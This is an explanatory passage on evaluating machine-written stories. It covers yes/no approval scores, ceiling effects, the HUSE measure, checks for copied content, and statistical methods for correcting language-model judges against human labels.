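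| GPT-3 | 4.22 | 4.52 | 4.58 | 4.60 | 3.20 |
| CNN | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 4.18 | 3.72 |

GPT-3 scores higher than CNN on four of the five properties and has a higher overall average, 4.22 against 4.07, but CNN's stories were rated more interesting. If interest counts for more than about 39% of the total, CNN scores higher overall. The ratings don't determine what that weight should be, and counting the properties each source wins implicitly weights them all equally.

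Many common property questions also test only for faults, so the dull story about Tom's day could pass them.

Yes/no questions can also test specific qualities of a text. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues drew up 14 yes/no tests of creativity in fiction, including whether the ending feels earned, the story avoids cliché, the characters are complex, and there is meaning below the surface. They took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had three language models each write a story from a short summary of each plot, for 48 stories in all. Ten experienced creative writers applied the tests, with three reading each story.

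| Writer | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| *New Yorker* authors | 84.7% |
| Claude | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% |

These are approval scores, averaged over 14 yes/no questions about properties of the text. Crowd evaluations use the same format, so yes/no answers can reveal large differences in quality if the questions are demanding and the raters know what to look for. GPT-3 matched or beat human writers on most of Xie and colleagues' criteria, but the later GPT-4 still failed most of the 14 tests.

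The comparison was hard for the models because *The New Yorker* publishes very few of the stories it receives. The models also date from 2023. The 14 tests, like any other list, are based on the premise that passing more of them makes a story better, but an unconventional story might fail several and still be excellent.

Readers also disagree about what quality is. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. If so, the better poem could get a lower approval score on a question such as "Does this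 poem make sense?"

In a 2025 study, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared the preferences of expert and lay readers. Writers with graduate training and three leading AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers then chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human. Lay readers' preferences were mixed.

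The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the machine's passages for both quality (odds ratio 1.87) and faithfulness to the author's style (odds ratio 8.16), and lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. This makes it unlikely that the experts had been marking down passages just because a machine wrote them. They had objected to something in the earlier passages that the extra training removed.

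Some publishers only need to know what their customers enjoy, so experts are not automatically right when they disagree with lay readers. A lay approval score is still good evidence of what similar lay readers think, and a low score on a basic property is good evidence of a fault. A high score doesn't show literary quality, because judging that takes harder questions and usually more experienced readers.

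### Scores near the ceiling

A question stops separating systems once nearly every text gets a yes, which is known as a ceiling effect. Grammar and fluency reached this point early. Fluency separated systems least in Xie and colleagues' study, as the gaps between GPT-3's average rating and that of the best older system show:

| Stories | Fluency | Coherence | Relatedness | Logic | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
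| Five-sentence stories | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Stories from forum prompts | 0.92 | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.49 |
| News stories | 0.59 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 0.92 |

Fluency had the smallest gap in all three sets, and again when 15 university volunteers rated stories written for different prompts. A researcher who asked only about fluency would have seen GPT-3 as a modest improvement.

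Yes/no answers are even less sensitive when approval is close to 100%. Suppose 1% of system A's stories contain a grammatical error and 2% of system B's do. B produces twice as many stories with errors, but the approval scores are 99% and 98%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability requires about 2,300 independent answers per system, compared with 571 for the earlier example of 80% against 73%.

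That calculation assumes perfect raters. If raters reject 5% of clean stories and overlook half of the real errors, the scores become 94.6% and 94.1%. The gap is then less than half a point, and detecting it takes about 41,000 answers per system. Most of the no answers are mistaken rejections of clean stories, so the score reflects rater error more than the quality of the systems.

Researchers can keep scores below the ceiling by using longer texts. If the stories in this example have ten sentences, A makes an error in about 0.1% of its sentences and B in 0.2%. In stories of 100 sentences, 90.5% of A's and 81.9% of B's would then be free of errors, and about 250 answers per system would be enough to detect the difference. This works only if raters read all 100 sentences, and many crowd workers would not. Researchers can also ask a stricter question, have raters count errors, or have them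 choose between two texts.

Another option is to drop the fluency question. Chhun and colleagues left fluency and grammar out of HANNA's six criteria, partly because neither is specific to stories. The 2025 comparison of human and machine passages asked about style and overall quality instead. Language models now normally produce fluent text, so a fluency score near 100% seldom helps to choose between two models.

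Similar scores near the top of the scale are also poor evidence that a system matches human writers. Workers gave GPT-3's five-sentence stories 4.43 for coherence and the human ones 4.58, and the difference was not significant. But five sentences give a writer few chances to be incoherent, so a weaker and a stronger writer could both score well. On the forum prompts, GPT-3 scored higher than the human writers on all five criteria, partly because the researchers had cut the human stories off after ten sentences, which often left them without an ending.

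A score near the ceiling can still show that a system meets a minimum standard, but it can't be used to rank two systems that both meet it. A drop from 98% to 85% after a change to the system is a clear warning.

### One text at a time

A system that memorised one excellent story and printed it for every story request could get a 100% approval score if each rater saw it only once. Hashimoto and colleagues argued that this is a basic weakness of human evaluation. A rater who sees a single text can judge its quality, but can't tell what else the system would have written or whether it copied the text.

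"Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation" (2019) proposed measuring how well the best possible judge could tell a system's texts from human ones. The judge sees a text that is equally likely to come from either source and guesses which. The score is twice the judge's error rate, so it is 0 if the judge is always right and 1 if the judge can only guess, which means that the system's texts are distributed exactly like human ones.

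To guess as accurately as possible whether a person or the system wrote a text, a judge needs only the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the system would. The judge should answer "human" if the first is larger and "machine" otherwise.

Suppose people would give a news item one of ten headlines, each 10% of the time, and a system always uses the first. A human rater finds nothing wrong with that headline and can only guess whether a person or the system wrote it, so a score based on the rater alone, calculated as twice the error rate, would be 1. A judge who knows both probabilities answers "machine" for the first headline and "human" for the other nine. The judge errs only when a person chose the first headline, which is 10% of the human headlines, or 5% of all headlines, so the score is 0.10.

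In practice, the system's own probability is often available, because a language model calculates one for every word it might write. For the human probability, Hashimoto and colleagues used their typicality ratings. They call the resulting measure HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. It works like this:

1. Collect 100 human sentences and 100 from the system.
2. Give each sentence two numbers, its average typicality rating and the logarithm of the system's probability for it, divided by its length.
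3. Take one sentence at a time and find the 16 others whose two numbers are most similar.
4. Guess that the sentence comes from the same source as most of those 16.
5. Double the share of wrong guesses.

The same calculation with the typicality ratings alone gives a quality score. Any further drop after adding the system's probabilities must come from a lack of variety, so the variety score is 1 + HUSE − quality.

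The researchers used this to study temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. If a model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 changes those chances to about 96% and 4%. They also tested a program that retrieves the most relevant ending from a collection of existing stories instead of writing one.

| Task | Method | Quality | Variety | HUSE |
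|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings | temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings | retrieved | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Judged by human ratings alone, lowering the temperature looks like a large improvement. But it made the model's output much less varied, and HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, fell. Copying existing endings tripled the quality score but reduced HUSE to zero. In one example, the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" and the model's headline for the same story both got a typicality rating of 4.3, although the model would almost never have written the human one.

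HUSE requires the system's probabilities, which companies don't always provide, and about 20 workers per sentence, or more when the system is good. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it only on single sentences. A low score shows that a system's texts differ from human ones, but a high score doesn't show that they are the same, because the typicality ratings may have missed a difference.

The measure also treats human variety as the ideal. This makes sense for a system that writes stories for many readers, but variety doesn't matter to someone who needs one good headline. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only quality. They also found that models always produced varied text when they sampled words at the normal temperature, and concluded that human evaluation is suitable for such systems.

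Xie and colleagues' study shows that the problem isn't limited to repetition. Their GPT-3 stories did very well with both the crowd workers and the university volunteers. Plagiarism software found little overlap in wording, with similarity scores of 4% for the five-sentence stories, 3% for the forum prompts and 14% for the news. Because the software compares only words, the researchers also checked ten forum-prompt stories and ten news stories by hand, searching the web for names and long phrases.

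One of the ten forum stories retold a story from Wikipedia. Seven of the ten news stories followed real reports, and most of the details, such as names and prison sentences, were accurate. With only ten stories, the true share of news stories that follow real reports could be between about 40% and 89%. The headlines were also real, so a model trained on text about the events would naturally reproduce details from it. That would be good in a news summary, but it matters if the ratings are supposed to show that GPT-3 can invent a story as well as a person can, because the raters had no way to tell recalled stories from invented ones.

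HUSE might also have missed this, because a model that retells real events in new words can still assign a reasonable probability to headlines and stories it has never seen. Detecting the retelling requires searching the sources, as Xie and colleagues did.

Simple automatic checks can reveal a lack of variety. Xie and colleagues used BLEU to measure how much each story's wording overlapped with other stories from the same source. For the forum prompts, the overlap score was 37.5 for GPT-3 and 27.1 for the human writers, so the stories that raters preferred were also more alike. Another check is to show a rater five stories from one system and ask whether they are too similar.

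Small samples often miss rare failures. Although every prompt was in English, 14 of 1,000 GPT-3 stories were partly or wholly in another language. A random sample of 20 of these stories would have a 75% chance of including none of the 14.

An approval score is good evidence of how readers will receive a single text, which is what matters to someone who wants one story or headline. For a system that will write hundreds of texts for the same readers, researchers also need to measure variety. To support a claim that the system is original, they need to search for the sources of its texts.

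## Language models answering the same questions

Among the papers that Yang and colleagues analysed, fewer than 1% used a language-model judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025, while the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one, after adjusting for year, task and conference. This suggests that judges haven't simply replaced people. But only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a judge, checked its answers against human ones. Over all six years, 179 papers used both methods without comparing them, although in three quarters of these, people and the judge had assessed at least one of the same qualities.

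When researchers did compare language models' ratings with people's, agreement depended on the question. In 70 papers that annotators read by hand, the models' scores correlated moderately well with people's on overall quality, but the median correlation on fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Noisy human ratings may explain part of this. The average of three workers' coherence ratings for the HANNA stories had a reliability of 0.29, so even a model that perfectly predicted readers' average opinion would have a correlation of only √0.29, or about 0.54, with the three-worker average. When nearly every text is fluent, the ratings also hardly vary, which lowers the correlation.

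### Asking a judge yes/no questions

The simplest method is to put the text and a question such as "Is this story consistent?" in a prompt, tell the model to answer yes or no, and count the answers. The answers then depend on how the model interprets "consistent", so many researchers use a checklist that breaks a quality into narrower yes/no questions. For the story prompt about a lighthouse keeper who has never seen the sea, a checklist could include "Is the main character a lighthouse keeper?" and "Does the story avoid any mention of the keeper having seen the sea before?"

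A story's score is usually the percentage of yes answers on its checklist. It differs from an approval score because it combines many questions about one story. A system with a checklist score of 80% may fail the same item in every story.

Researchers write checklists by hand or have a language model generate them. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this, describes both checklists for individual prompts and checklists shared by a whole collection of texts. A shared checklist makes scores easier to compare, but only an individual one can cover details specific to one prompt. The judge's instructions in *HelloBench* (2024), a benchmark for long generated texts, describe the checklist items as yes/no questions but allow partial scores such as 0.25 and 0.5.

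Early reports on checklists were favourable. Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) reported that *Check-Eval*'s scores correlated more strongly with human judgments than those of earlier judging methods. In tests of *CheckEval* (2024), a different method, yes/no questions raised the average agreement between judge models by 0.45, though models that agree with one another can still disagree with people.

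*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of generating checklists on eight judge models. The judges evaluated chatbots' answers to instructions, either by choosing the better of two answers or by rating a single answer from 1 to 5. The researchers compared judging without a checklist, with one every time, and with one only when the judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent.

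Checklists helped somewhat when models compared pairs of texts. Six of the eight models agreed least with people when they used no checklist, and using checklists selectively made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist method. When models rated texts, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48. No method of generating checklists was best throughout.

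The researchers also looked for individual checklist items that moved a judge's ratings further from people's. They considered more than 85% of the ones they examined usable, and most of those matched criteria that people had written for the same task. The problem may have been the human ratings, since the correlation between the expert raters was only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The study doesn't show how closely the percentage of yes answers matches people's ratings, because its judges gave a separate overall verdict after filling in the checklist, and the researchers compared only that verdict with people's.

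### Testing whether a judge can replace raters

Human answers are still necessary to find out whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that a correlation or an accuracy figure can't settle this, because nobody has agreed how high it must be. They propose comparing the judge with each rater in turn. With a yes/no question, three raters (Ann, Ben and Cleo) and 100 stories, the test works like this:

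1. Leave Ann out. For each story, calculate what share of the other raters gave the same answer as the judge, and what share gave the same answer as Ann.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as Ann's, and give Ann a point if hers is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point if they tie.
3. Divide each total by the number of stories.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than Ann's result minus a penalty. The penalty reflects the extra cost of human answers. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
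5. Do the same for Ben and Cleo, then correct for running three tests. The researchers recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when the tests are related.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge and Ann give the same answer on 80 of 100 stories. On the other 20, Ben and Cleo both side with Ann 8 times, both side with the judge 6 times, and split 6 times. Ann then scores 94% and the judge 92%. The judge is 2 points behind, but the test only checks whether it is less than 10 points behind, so it is 8 points inside the limit. The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, which puts the judge 2.1 standard errors inside the limit, and p is about 0.018. If the results for Ben and Cleo are similar, the judge wins all three comparisons. A pass therefore doesn't mean the judge is better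 than a person, or even as good.

The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and each rater should judge at least 30. This suits a small panel of regular raters better than a typical Mechanical Turk study, where few workers may judge that many items.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. In a dataset of yes/no questions about how news articles frame climate change, all four models from Google and OpenAI won against every rater. In a dataset of news summaries rated by three experts, no model passed until the prompt included four sample ratings. When the researchers tested each quality separately, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.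 Researchers should therefore run the test separately for each property question.

A pass also means little if the raters are careless. Calderon and colleagues note that disagreement between raters adds noise, which makes it harder for a judge to pass. But if the three raters and the judge all answered by coin toss, the judge would be exactly as good as any rater, and with 100 stories and a penalty of 0.1 it would win each comparison about 63% of the time before the correction.

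### Correcting the judge's score

A judge that passes the test can still give a misleading score, because its errors need not cancel out. Imagine a judge that says yes to 95% of good texts and to 50% of bad ones. If 80% of a system's texts are good, the judge will say yes to

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86%

of them. Another system with 73% good texts would get 83%, so the judge reduces a real gap of 7 points to about 3.

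Researchers who know the judge's two error rates can reverse the calculation to find the true share of good texts. The judge would say yes to 50% of the texts if all of them were bad and to 95% if all of them were good. The observed 86% is 36 points above the bottom of this 45-point range, so the true share is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

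Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so people have to label some texts that the judge has also evaluated. If a judge evaluates 1,000 stories, and people label 200 others, of which 160 are good and 40 bad, the variance of the corrected score is

(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 1,000 + 0.2² × 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 40 + 0.8² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 160) ÷ 0.45²

The first term comes from the judge's answers about the 1,000 stories, and the others come from the estimates of the two error rates. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% interval is about 70% to 90%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary yes and no answers, much like the Agresti–Coull shortcut. In their simulations, an interval based on the judge's uncorrected score almost never contained the true share, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

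The corrected interval is valid, but it is about twice as wide as the interval from the 200 human labels alone, which would be 74.5% to 85.5%. Dividing by 0.45 magnifies every source of uncertainty, so a judge has to be quite accurate before it improves on the human labels. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad texts would have to be right about 89% of the time when the true share is 80%, even with an unlimited number of texts to evaluate. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

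A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it evaluates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark exam answers by two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. A useful measure is the gap between a judge's yes rates on correct and incorrect answers, which is 45 points in the example above. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap in biology was 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison in biology confidently favoured the wrong model.

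This could easily happen with stories. If the judge answers yes to 50% of system A's bad stories but to 70% of system B's, B will score 88% even though only 73% of its stories are good. Correcting this score with A's error rates gives 85%, which makes B appear 5 points better than A when it is 7 points worse. To rule this out, people need to label texts from each system.

### Prediction-powered inference

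*Prediction-powered inference* is another method, and it doesn't require estimating error rates. It takes the judge's average over all the texts and adds the average difference between human and judge answers (human minus judge) on a labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the error-rate correction.

With the same judge and the same stories, it works like this:

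1. The judge says yes to 86% of the 1,000 stories that only it has evaluated.
2. For each of the 200 labelled stories, count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and subtract the judge's answer from the human one. The result is −1 for 20 bad stories that the judge approved, +1 for 8 good stories that it rejected, and 0 for the other 172.
3. The average difference is (8 − 20) ÷ 200, or −6 points. Adding this to 86% gives 80%.

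The confidence interval combines the uncertainty of the two averages. The variance of the judge's average is 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00012. The 200 differences have a variance of 0.136, so the variance of their average is 0.136 ÷ 200, or 0.00068. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Extending the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives 74.4% to 85.6%. If several raters label each story, researchers can use the story's percentage of yes answers in step 2.

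Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 differences, so the method works best when the judge and people seldom disagree. With this lenient judge, the interval is no narrower than the one from human labels alone. A refinement called power tuning multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, normally between 0 and 1:

human average on the labelled stories + weight × (judge's average on the other stories − judge's average on the labelled stories)

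A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.5. The table shows the margin on each side of the score for this judge and for one that approves only 5% of bad stories:

| Method | Judge approves 50% of bad stories | Judge approves 5% of bad stories |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | 10.3 points | 4.4 points |
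| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| The same with power tuning | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |

With power tuning, 1,000 answers from the lenient judge add as much precision as about 58 more human labels, and 1,000 from the stricter judge add as much as about 310. The table is also consistent with a proof by Chen and colleagues that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples.

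The method needs enough labels to estimate the differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels, and the software the paper describes requires at least 15 labelled items.

The labelled texts must also be a random sample of the texts under evaluation. If the 200 labelled stories came from an older, worse system, people might approve only 50% of them, while the judge would approve 72.5%. Subtracting that 22.5-point difference from the new system's score of 86% would give 63.5%, although its true share is 80%. The error-rate correction would still give 80% if the judge's error rates were the same for both systems, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But Fiedler's biology results show that researchers can't count on stable error rates, so labelling a fresh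 sample for each system is safer with either method.

### The case for and against replacing raters

Language model judges are cheap and fast, and they can evaluate thousands of texts that would be too expensive to send to crowd workers. They don't get tired or hurry through a story to earn more per hour, as many crowd workers do. They are also more consistent than a changing group of workers if the researcher keeps the same model, prompt and settings.

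Adding stories that only a language model has judged helps less on questions of taste. In the invented study, the correlation between two raters' answers about the same story was 0.3. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of readers would approve of each story couldn't predict how a particular reader would answer. With 200 human answers about different stories and 1,000 stories that only the judge had evaluated, the judge would improve the estimate only as much as about 67 more human answers would. The stricter judge in the table is possible only for questions on which readers mostly agree, such as whether one statement contradicts another.

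A language model judge's consistency can also hide errors, because it has the same biases on every story and asking it again mostly repeats them, whereas some of the individual biases of 300 different people would cancel out. The judge may favour text like its own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could often recognise their own summaries, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured them. A story-writing system built on the same model as the judge could therefore gain an unfair advantage. A large sample wouldn't reveal this, but a separate labelled sample for each system would.

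*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have adopted language models as judges too early. It cites evidence that models often apply their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Crowd workers may do much the same when they answer every question from one overall impression, so this evidence supports keeping careful experts more than it supports keeping crowd workers.

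Chehbouni and colleagues' stronger objection is that the human labels are a poor standard for comparison. In SummEval, the set of news summaries that Calderon and colleagues also used, raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries at once. Their instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences. Later researchers used these ratings to check language-model judges but gave the judges different instructions. One study defined fluency differently and had the judges score it from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and had them either score summaries from 1 to 10 or choose between two. A low correlation in such a study could mean that the judge was bad, that the raters were inconsistent, or that the two had answered different questions.

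Better human evaluations would make checks of language-model judges more reliable, but Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in how researchers documented the evaluations they used. The checks are even less reliable when crowd workers secretly use a language model, because a judge then scores higher for agreeing with another model.
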